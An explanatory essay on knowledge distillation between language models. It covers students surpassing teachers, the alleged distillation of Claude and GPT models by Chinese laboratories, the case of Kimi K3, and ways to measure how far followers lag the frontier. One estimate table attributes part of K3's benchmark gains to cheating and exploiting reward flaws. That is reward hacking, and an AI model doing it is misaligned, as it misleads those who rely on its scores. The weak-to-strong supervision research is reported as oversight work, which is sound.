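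Both methods need the teacher's token probabilities, so a customer of a closed model would have to rely on voting, checks or several teachers.

### When the student brings knowledge of its own

Even a student that copies a single teacher can surpass it, because it never copies the teacher perfectly. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition models, then used each one to teach a new model of identical design. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, all four students of one design made fewer errors than their teachers. The smallest student had an error rate of 16.95%, compared with its teacher's 18.25%. The gains were less reliable on an easier set with 10 categories, where five of eight students beat their teachers. Having each student teach the next helped for only a few generations.

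The students in the CIFAR-100 comparison learned only from their teachers' probabilities, without the correct labels. But the teachers classified nearly all the training pictures correctly, so the labels were implicit in their output. A student could copy its teacher's almost perfect answers on those pictures and then do better than the teacher on new ones, where the teacher made more mistakes. The study's two language-model teachers had learned their training text much less well, and their students improved only when trained on both the teacher's output and the real text.

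Later work confirmed that students often fail to match their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that a student's predictions can differ widely from its teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly. It also found that this mismatch can help the student when both models have the same design, but that closer copying produced better students when the teacher was a large group of models. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how closely a student agrees with its teacher and how well the student performs.

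A student with much more knowledge than its teacher can go further. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 answer questions from 22 language datasets, then fine-tuned GPT-4 on its answers, mistakes included. They measured the result as

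share of gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct answers. If the weak teacher scored 60%, the ceiling was 90% and the student reached 75%, the share would be 50%.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the loss included a term that strengthened the model's confidence in its own predictions, even where the teacher disagreed. On other tasks, students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and almost nothing on chess puzzles with the weakest teachers.

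A GPT-2-level model has few skills to teach GPT-4. Its answers mainly showed GPT-4 what the task was, and GPT-4 did the task with knowledge from pretraining. When the student was far stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell with longer training as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should imitate the teacher perfectly and do no better than it, as the ceiling argument predicts.

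### Lu and Liu's 24 teachers

Lu and Liu studied weak teachers in pretraining, where the student also learns from the text itself. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four model sizes and six amounts of web text. Each taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters, which read 50 billion tokens and learned from a mixture of the real next token and the teacher's probabilities. The table shows how much each teacher improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, compared with the same student trained without a teacher.

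| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

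A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training improved the student by 1.3%, even though it was smaller and less trained than the student. The largest improvements, both 4.3%, came from a teacher of the student's size with six times as much training, and from the largest teacher after only 30 billion tokens. The largest teacher became less useful with more training, another instance of the capacity gap.

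These percentages are relative. The student scored 40.1% without a teacher, so a gain of 1.3% is only about half a percentage point, and may partly be noise. The same small teacher helped less after more training, and at 30 billion tokens it made the student slightly worse at predicting text. Lu and Liu also report each teacher's best result from six ways of weighting the mixture, which favours lucky runs.

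The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a student can overtake a stronger teacher. The student was already ahead of the small teacher, which scored 37.8%. A gain of 4.3% takes it to about 41.8%, still below the 43.2% scored by the same-size teacher that produced this gain. Lu and Liu show that a student can learn something from a weaker model as long as it keeps learning from real text. For most of the weaker teachers, the best mixture gave the teacher's probabilities a weight of only 20%. The main experiment used students far smaller than a commercial model, and the method requires token probabilities, so the results are weak evidence about what a laboratory could gain from a closed model's text.

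### Claude Sonnet and GLM 5.1

Lambert's example of a student beating its teacher comes from Anthropic, a frontier laboratory whose Claude Opus models are normally larger and more capable than its Claude Sonnet models. He recalls in Interconnects that Sonnet was once ahead of Opus, probably in version 3.5, and credits much of this to Anthropic distilling it well from Opus checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). He compares the claim that distillation could never let Chinese models pass the American frontier to saying that Sonnet could never beat Opus.

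He gives no source for how Anthropic trained Sonnet. Even if he is right, the teacher may have been a newer, unreleased Opus, in which case Sonnet beat the public Opus but not necessarily its teacher. Anthropic also had complete access to both models and could add newer data and methods. The example makes it plausible that a smaller model can overtake a larger one within a company, but it is weak evidence that an outsider who sees only text could do the same.

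Lebovic's example is GLM 5.1, an outsider that beat Claude Opus 4.6 on his private hacking test. The test uses security flaws that he and his colleagues discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws aren't public, so developers probably didn't train their models on them, and an attack either works or fails. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also beat Opus 4.6, and a much smaller Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat it in some of the scenarios. The previous generation of Qwen models did far worse, even though the large one scored well on public benchmarks.

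This is better evidence than a public benchmark, but ten scenarios are a small sample. The small Qwen model's success also suggests that Opus 4.6 may have been unusually weak on these tasks. A model that refuses to attack a system scores as badly as one that doesn't know how, so differences in safety training could also have affected the scores. Above all, the distillation is only alleged. Even if GLM 5.1 did learn from Opus 4.6, its developer, Z.ai, could have improved it further with reinforcement learning on security tasks. The case is therefore evidence against the White House's statement that distilled models don't replicate the original's full performance, but it doesn't show that distillation put GLM 5.1 ahead.

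### The student that needs its teacher least

The students most able to surpass a teacher usually need one least. GPT-4 could surpass a GPT-2-level teacher because it already had the necessary knowledge, and training it on correct answers from people would have worked better. A laboratory with good automatic checks can filter out a teacher's mistakes, but it can also use those checks to train its own model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. Weaker students benefit more obviously but tend to stay behind their teachers. Fang and colleagues' smallest student gained 28 points from its 30-billion-parameter teacher but still scored 21 points below it.

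Their largest student seems to contradict this, since it gained 39 points and overtook the same teacher. But it would fit the pattern if it already had much of that ability in its thinking mode. Testing the student in that mode before distillation would help show whether it did.

The conflict is less severe for a laboratory whose strengths differ from its teacher's. If its model is better at programming and worse at science, it can distil the teacher's knowledge of science, keep its lead in programming and end up with the better model overall. To do this, its model must already lead in some field. Even then, it only surpasses the version of the teacher that supplied the answers, and the teacher's owner may have replaced that version since.

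## How much do Chinese laboratories owe to distillation?

Chinese laboratories are the main real-world test of what distillation can do. They have strong base models and skilled researchers but too few chips, and American companies accuse them of querying American models on a far larger scale than any of the academic experiments. There is much more public evidence about how much they took than about how much it helped them.

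### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China, through more than 16 million exchanges. In a 10 June letter to two senators, the company accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The table combines the two disclosures, with Alibaba's targets taken from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

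| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, and answers on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding and tool use |
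| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

Alibaba's exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, averaging about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter.

Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February disclosure with high confidence from network data and request metadata, and that other companies had sometimes seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newest model was worth distilling from, although the strongest model is often not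 the best teacher.

These are still one company's allegations about its competitors. SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified the counts, that they are lower bounds and that they cover different periods.

Anthropic also says the laboratories wanted either good answers to train on or tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning from Claude. This supports Ben Thompson's view that a teacher can contribute to reinforcement learning as well as to fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the contribution was large. R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts. If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges for grading, with one attempt in each, Claude could have graded less than 3% of that number.

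### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in their joint advisory and added two companies, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations:

- DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024.
- Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025.
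- Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax had extracted reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning.
- StepFun had targeted reasoning and coding in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, the agencies took the scale of the activity as a sign of its importance to Chinese industrial policy. Scale is weak evidence of importance here, because data from Claude is cheap compared with a large training run, so a laboratory might collect a lot of it even for a modest improvement.

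The advisory also disputes the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave in December 2024 as the cost of training its V3 model, because the figure leaves out data acquired through distillation. The objection is fair, but that data may have cost little. Ten billion tokens at $15 per million would cost $150,000, less than 3% of DeepSeek's figure. The data could have saved DeepSeek far more than that, since producing it independently might have taken a stronger model than the company had.

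The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not imply that Beijing directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Beijing had already rejected similar accusations as baseless in July, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

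### More exchanges, better models?

Sokhansanj noted in July that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's February disclosure, yet its models were among China's most powerful. If distillation were the main source of Chinese progress, one might expect the heaviest users of Claude to have the best models. Sokhansanj suggested that DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been closer to what every AI company does.

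MiniMax made almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but its models have attracted less attention. *On Kimi K3*, a July 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, lists ten occasions since R1 on which people might have concluded that China was catching up. Four involved DeepSeek models, three involved Moonshot's, and none involved MiniMax's or Alibaba's. The list reflects excitement as much as ability, but the labs that made more exchanges tend to appear on it less often.

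This has several possible explanations that are consistent with distillation being useful. Anthropic can count only the exchanges with Claude that it detects. In a February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models through "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", and Mahmood cited the memo in testimony to the same committee in April. DeepSeek may therefore have taken far more from American models than Anthropic counted. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* named DeepSeek and Moonshot as developers drawing on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September.

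A small number of exchanges can also be valuable. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert guesses, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. The s1 project got a large improvement from only 1,000 traces.

Finally, the weakest laboratories may distil the most. If a weak laboratory distils heavily and moves from far behind to slightly behind, it will still look worse than a strong laboratory that distils little. Comparing laboratories therefore can't show how much distillation helped unless one also knows how good each would have been without it.

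### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model yet. The headline *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reflected the first reaction, but Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

About a week later, OSTP director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. He didn't explain how the government knew about the distillation, according to CyberScoop. The same week, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios'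 *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By the end of September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Kratsios's two accusations are competing explanations for K3's ability. The more banned chips Moonshot had, the more of that ability could have come from Moonshot's own pretraining and reinforcement learning.

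The 37 days also limit what Fable could have contributed. K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, so Moonshot had probably done most of the pretraining before Fable came out. Fine-tuning is much faster, and MiniMax showed that a laboratory can switch to a new teacher within a day. So Fable could have supplied data for a late round of fine-tuning, but hardly for pretraining. Moonshot may also have had less than 37 days, since eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable to 12 June, three days after the model's release. Older Claude models are a more plausible source for much of the data, because Anthropic had already reported Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in February.

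There is good evidence that K3 learned from Claude's writing in some way. One user quoted by thezvi found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Another noticed that its reasoning followed Claude's pattern, including ending with decisions about formatting. Jan Betley reported that K3, like Claude, gives lower odds of an AI bubble bursting when the question is about investing in Anthropic.

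These habits don't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude. The imitation models of 2023 picked up ChatGPT's style while learning almost none of its knowledge, so a model may well sound like Claude without gaining much from it. Some of Claude's text also reaches training sets through ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek found with answers from OpenAI's models. But one in ten seems high for accidental exposure.

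K3's weaknesses might be more revealing than its style. One security specialist found that it did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his tests, which is surprising for a model so good at programming. This is possibly because Fable refuses many security tasks, so a student would have few examples to learn from. But on another private security test, K3 performed about as well as GPT-5.5. K3 also beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus on a computational biology benchmark in which Fable refused most of the requests. K3 therefore isn't consistently weak in the areas where Fable refuses requests, although older Claude models may have refused less.

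### The case against distillation alone

Several researchers think distillation alone can't account for K3. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, credited a small, talented team with strong research in reinforcement learning, model design and data. He noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of the success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

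Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, didn't think distillation could explain away K3's performance. His view deserves some extra weight because OpenAI has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 was the first real challenge to the idea that Chinese laboratories were merely distilling American models. K3 had just come first on one of Arena's coding leaderboards, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But Arena ranks models by users' votes, which can reward style as much as ability. Strong results on private tests with checkable answers would be better evidence for his argument.

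Moonshot's own explanation is that changes to K3's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times more efficient than K2 at turning computing power into ability. If so, the improvement is in the same range as the severalfold saving that Epoch AI tentatively attributes to distillation. But Moonshot may have counted the effect of distilled data as part of its improved "data recipes".

K3's performance may not need a special explanation. According to thezvi, a preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index put it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. thezvi considers distillation clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. The score is evidence against Fable having caused a sudden jump. It is weaker evidence about distillation in general, which may also have contributed to the earlier models' scores.

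The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3 lagged further in pretraining than in later training. This would be expected if Moonshot used Claude mainly for fine-tuning data, and thezvi attributes it partly to distillation. A laboratory short of chips but good at reinforcement learning might show the same pattern.

Hardly anyone in the dispute claims that distillation explains everything. Saying it doesn't work "alone" leaves open whether it contributed 5% or 80%.

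### Main reason, or one factor among several?

In November 2026, Reuters cited an American official who said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. It also cited two people familiar with Chinese developers, who called distillation only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

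Both could be right because they may explain different things. The table shows invented scores for a leader and a follower over one year.

| | Leader | Follower | Follower without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 160 | 150 | 150 |
| End of the year | 170 | 166 | 162 |

Distillation contributed 4 of the follower's 16 points of improvement, or a quarter, and the rest came from other work. But the gap narrowed by 6 points, from 10 to 4, and would have narrowed by only 2 without distillation, so distillation accounted for two thirds of the narrowing. When the leader is also improving quickly, a small advantage can determine whether the follower narrows the gap.

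Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring the answers, and training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model that coordinates other AI agents.

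In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not tell companies to distil American models. Eight agencies included support for distillation in a January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

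The investigation shows that distillation is widespread. It provides less evidence about flagship models, because the published projects mostly trained small models with teachers that were no longer at the frontier. A company has little reason to publish how it used a rival's best model in violation of the rival's terms.

The shrinking gap also doesn't show what caused it. SCSP is strongly concerned about distillation but warns that "Convergence does not establish causation". It recognises real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmarks can't separate them from the effects of distillation.

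SCSP's own figures show why. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown again to about 9 points. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. (SCSP estimated the earlier values by eye from a chart.)

Most of the narrowing therefore came before or around the start of the campaigns that the agencies date to late 2024, and the gap then widened while the campaigns were under way. Although this timing suggests that distillation did little, it does not justify that conclusion or the opposite one. Chinese developers could have trained on ChatGPT's answers before anyone was watching closely, and without distillation the gap might have widened further in 2025. A comparison made in January 2025 also favors China, because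 DeepSeek had just released a strong model.

Specialists who study these data closely haven't settled the question. Nathan Lambert and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI spent 13 minutes of a September podcast on whether distillation explains the US-China gap. Introducing the episode in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) stressed how uncertain they both were about where AI was heading.

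### Gavin Leech's estimate

The independent AI researcher Gavin Leech has put a number on the contribution. He guessed what lay behind K3's "outsized benchmark gains", and thezvi quotes his breakdown:

| Source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning the model to benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning it to common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in rewards | 20% |
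| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| New ideas that American laboratories weren't already using | 10% |
| Broader gains that extend to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Of the 15 points for distillation, Leech gave 3 to copying Claude's outputs, 5 to having frontier models grade Moonshot's own synthetic data, and 7 to using them as judges to pick the best answers. By his estimate, Claude mattered four times as much for assessing material as for writing it. That differs from the popular picture of a student copying its teacher's answers. It is also in some tension with Lambert's view that the strongest models are too expensive and unreliable to serve as graders, although Lambert was mainly discussing grading during reinforcement learning.

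Leech's figures are a guess, with no published calculation or experiment behind them. In *America First*, the blogger mtslive used them to argue that Chinese progress may depend on American models, but described the argument as speculation and admitted not knowing how confident Leech was.

The 15% refers to gains on benchmarks, and Leech attributed 45% of those gains to benchmark tuning and cheating, which add little real ability. Without these, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 55 points, or 27%. Without shallow generalisation as well, it accounts for 15 of 35, or 43%. By the same estimate, distillation could therefore be called a minor factor in K3's scores or a major one in its genuine improvement. The categories may also overlap, because a laboratory can use Claude to write practice questions that resemble a benchmark.

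### Why a percentage may not exist

Even with full access to Moonshot's records, an investigator might not be able to assign distillation a single share of the credit for a model's abilities. Different kinds of training can achieve the same result, so the contribution of each depends on which others are used.

DeepSeek's work on R1 shows how much the estimated contribution of reasoning traces can depend on how it is measured. Counted in the order of training, fine-tuning on the traces supplied 74% of the points DeepSeek's model gained on AIME 2024, and reinforcement learning supplied the rest. But R1-Zero, which skipped the traces, ended up with a slightly higher score, so by that comparison the traces contributed nothing to the final result. The two runs weren't identical, and the traces came from DeepSeek's own models, but the contribution of traces from Claude would be just as hard to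 measure.

A model may need a teacher's solutions to get its first successes in reinforcement learning. In that case, neither the solutions nor the reinforcement learning would have achieved much alone, so any division of credit between them would be arbitrary.

American models can also help Chinese laboratories in ways that counts of distillation exchanges don't include. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's domestic computing power, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. In the second group they list smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning staff, and the help researchers get from American models in their daily work. A Chinese engineer who uses Claude to fix a training program benefits from an American model without distilling it. Chinese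 companies can also train on one another's open-weight models, which pass on some of what they learned from American ones.

The people with the best information have reasons to withhold it or interpret it in their own favour. Chinese developers know what they trained on, but could face sanctions for saying so. American providers can see the requests sent to their models, but not how the responses are used in training. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it doesn't compare models trained with and without distillation. It also supports export controls on chips, and argues that people who overlook distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that those controls have failed. That argument may be correct, but exchange counts aren't enough to establish it.

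### Training the same model twice

A matched training run would give the clearest answer. A laboratory would train two copies of one model with the same computing power, one with the teacher's data and one without, and compare them with its previous model:

share of the improvement = (score with teacher data − score without) / (score with teacher data − previous model's score)

If the previous model scored 146, the copy with teacher data scored 158 and the copy without it scored 154, distillation would account for 4 of the 12 points gained, or a third.

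The copy without teacher data would need a fair substitute, because a developer without Claude would in practice use an open-weight teacher, hire people to write examples or do more reinforcement learning. Simply removing the data would measure the effect of losing Claude without replacing it. Giving both copies the same total budget would show how much access to Claude helped compared with the next-best option. The tests would have to be private, since benchmark tuning could otherwise hide the difference.

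Moonshot has the data and the model to do this, but no obvious motive to publish the result. An outside group could do it with an open-weight base model that hadn't already been trained on much of Claude's writing, which makes K3 unsuitable. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, should study how much distillation contributes. He also wants it to check whether existing open-weight models would provide the same help, which is the comparison that matters for policy.

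In the September advisory, the agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A provider could instead add harmless, distinctive patterns to the answers it gives a random selection of suspicious accounts, then look for those patterns in Chinese models released later. This would show which answers ended up in training, though not how much they improved the model. It would also largely avoid The Next Web's objection to the agencies' version, which is that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers.

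### Before and after losing access

If American providers managed to shut a laboratory out, its subsequent progress would provide a test on a full-scale model. The simplest measure would be the gap to the frontier before and after. A better one would compare it with similar laboratories that kept their access:

effect = change in the gap for those shut out − change in the gap for the others

Suppose the laboratories that lost access went from 5 to 9 points behind the leaders, while the others went from 5 to 7. Losing access would then account for 2 of the 4 points by which the first group's gap grew, because the gap would have grown by the other 2 anyway.

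The results would take time to appear, because a laboratory can keep using answers it has already collected. A model released three months after the cutoff might be trained on almost as much teacher data as the one before it. The test also requires access to stop, and The Information's report on Astra suggests that it hadn't by the autumn of 2026.

A slowdown in American releases would also test how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. mtslive reasons that if Chinese progress follows public American models, American companies could slow it by releasing their advances more slowly. tilmanr and Schaeffer likewise ask what the gap would look like if American developers slowed down. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate after catching up with the last public American model, their progress would depend less on distillation than Washington believes.

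Events in late 2026 may allow an imperfect before-and-after comparison. On 16 November, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, while American companies were also trying to stop distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If Moonshot's next model is late, the delay alone won't show whether the cause was losing Claude's answers or losing the computing power to train on them. A laboratory that had its own chips in China but had relied just as heavily on American models would be more informative, because the crackdown on distillation would affect it much more than the loss of computing abroad.

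## Does distillation keep a follower behind the leader?

A student that beats its teacher can still trail the frontier, because the leader keeps improving its models while the follower collects outputs and trains the student. Whether the follower stays behind depends on how long distillation takes, how fast the leader improves and how much the follower adds through its own work.

### Chasing a moving target

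The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose slightly faster in the most recent year of the record, from 147.5 on 10 June 2025 to 162.5 on 9 June 2026.

Suppose a follower starts collecting outputs on the day the leader releases its best model. When the follower releases its student, the distance to the frontier in points is

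gap = g · (c + u)/12 − s

where

- g is the number of points the leader gains per year;
- c is the number of months the follower needs to collect outputs, train and release;
- u is the number of months by which the leader's best unreleased model is ahead of its best public one;
- s is the number of points by which the student beats its teacher, which is negative if the student falls short.

With g = 14, c = 3 and no unreleased models, the leader gains 14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points while the follower works. The student must therefore beat its teacher by 3.5 points to catch up with the leader. That is the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026). A student that only matches its teacher is three months behind the leader at release.

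| Months to release (c) | Points needed to match the public frontier | Points needed if the leader has an unreleased model 3 months ahead | Position on the public frontier if the student beats its teacher by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 months ahead |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 1.3 months behind |
| 6 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 4.3 months behind |
| 9 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 7.3 months behind |

Saving a month helps the follower as much as improving the student by 1.2 points. A follower can save time by keeping its base model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers 99 days after K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the newer model as the same base model with substantially more reinforcement learning. A one-month cycle would probably leave time only for some fine-tuning, which makes a large improvement over the teacher less likely.

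Unreleased models widen the gap because a follower can't distil a model it can't query. If the leader has each model for three months before selling access, a follower with c = 3 is 7 points behind the true frontier instead of 3.5, though public rankings would show only half of the 7-point gap.

In practice, new models come out at intervals, so a follower can also take the public lead for a while with a well-timed release. No public model beat GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7 points between 23 April and 9 June 2026. A student of GPT-5.5 Pro released in those weeks would have topped the ranking if it had beaten its teacher by any margin, and would have kept the lead until the next strong American release.

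A follower falls further behind between its own releases. If the follower needs three months to copy a teacher and releases a model every six months, its lag rises from three months on release day to nine just before the next release, and averages six.

### The measured lag

According to Epoch AI's index, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed them by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. That average is close to the six months in the example, but many other combinations of speed and skill would also produce it. The comparison ends in December 2025, before Kimi K3.

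SCSP puts K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163, a gap of 4.3 months at 14 points a year. Another way to measure K3's lag is to find when the frontier reached the same score. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 156.2 on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 on 5 March, so the frontier passed 158 at the end of February, about four and a half months before K3 came out. Both methods place K3 near the low end of the historical range.

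Other estimates for K3 come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) and from a joint American and British government assessment cited in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article drawing on The Economist, gives an autumn range for Chinese models in general. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the latest figures, from 3 December.

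| Follower | Compared on | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking and other cyber skills | about 6 months | CFR |
| Chinese models, October 2026 | Various estimates | 3 to 6 months | Stenlund |
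| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | 177 days | Raschka |

K3.1 Pro is the closest any of these followers has come to leading. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index when it appeared in October. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58. The Information had named Moonshot, which makes K3.1 Pro, among the laboratories drawing data from Astra. If some of that data went into K3.1 Pro, the student beat one of its teachers on this index about seven weeks after the teacher's release. It still didn't take the lead, because a different American company, Anthropic, had a better model.

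Raschka's 93 days may overstate how far behind K3.1 Pro was when it reached customers. He appears to count up to the day he was writing, 3 December, which would start the count on 1 September, only 52 days before customers got the model. The other 41 days would then have accumulated while Moonshot was preparing its next release. The same applies to Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

Some observers expect the lag to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

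### Why the estimates differ

The choice of index makes the largest difference. For K3, scaling01 found a lag of about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months on Epoch AI's, using the same model and the same date. Agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models are strong in both. The people who run that index choose the weights by hand. Epoch AI instead estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. In the usual form of this method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

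score = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · (ability − difficulty)))

where b is the benchmark's sharpness, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and an assumed sharpness of 0.2, K3 would score 65% with an ability of 158, and Fable 5 would score 83% with 163.

The choice of index even affects whether a follower is projected to overtake the leader. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's. Neither projection is reliable, because small changes in the slopes of the trend lines shift the crossing date by years.

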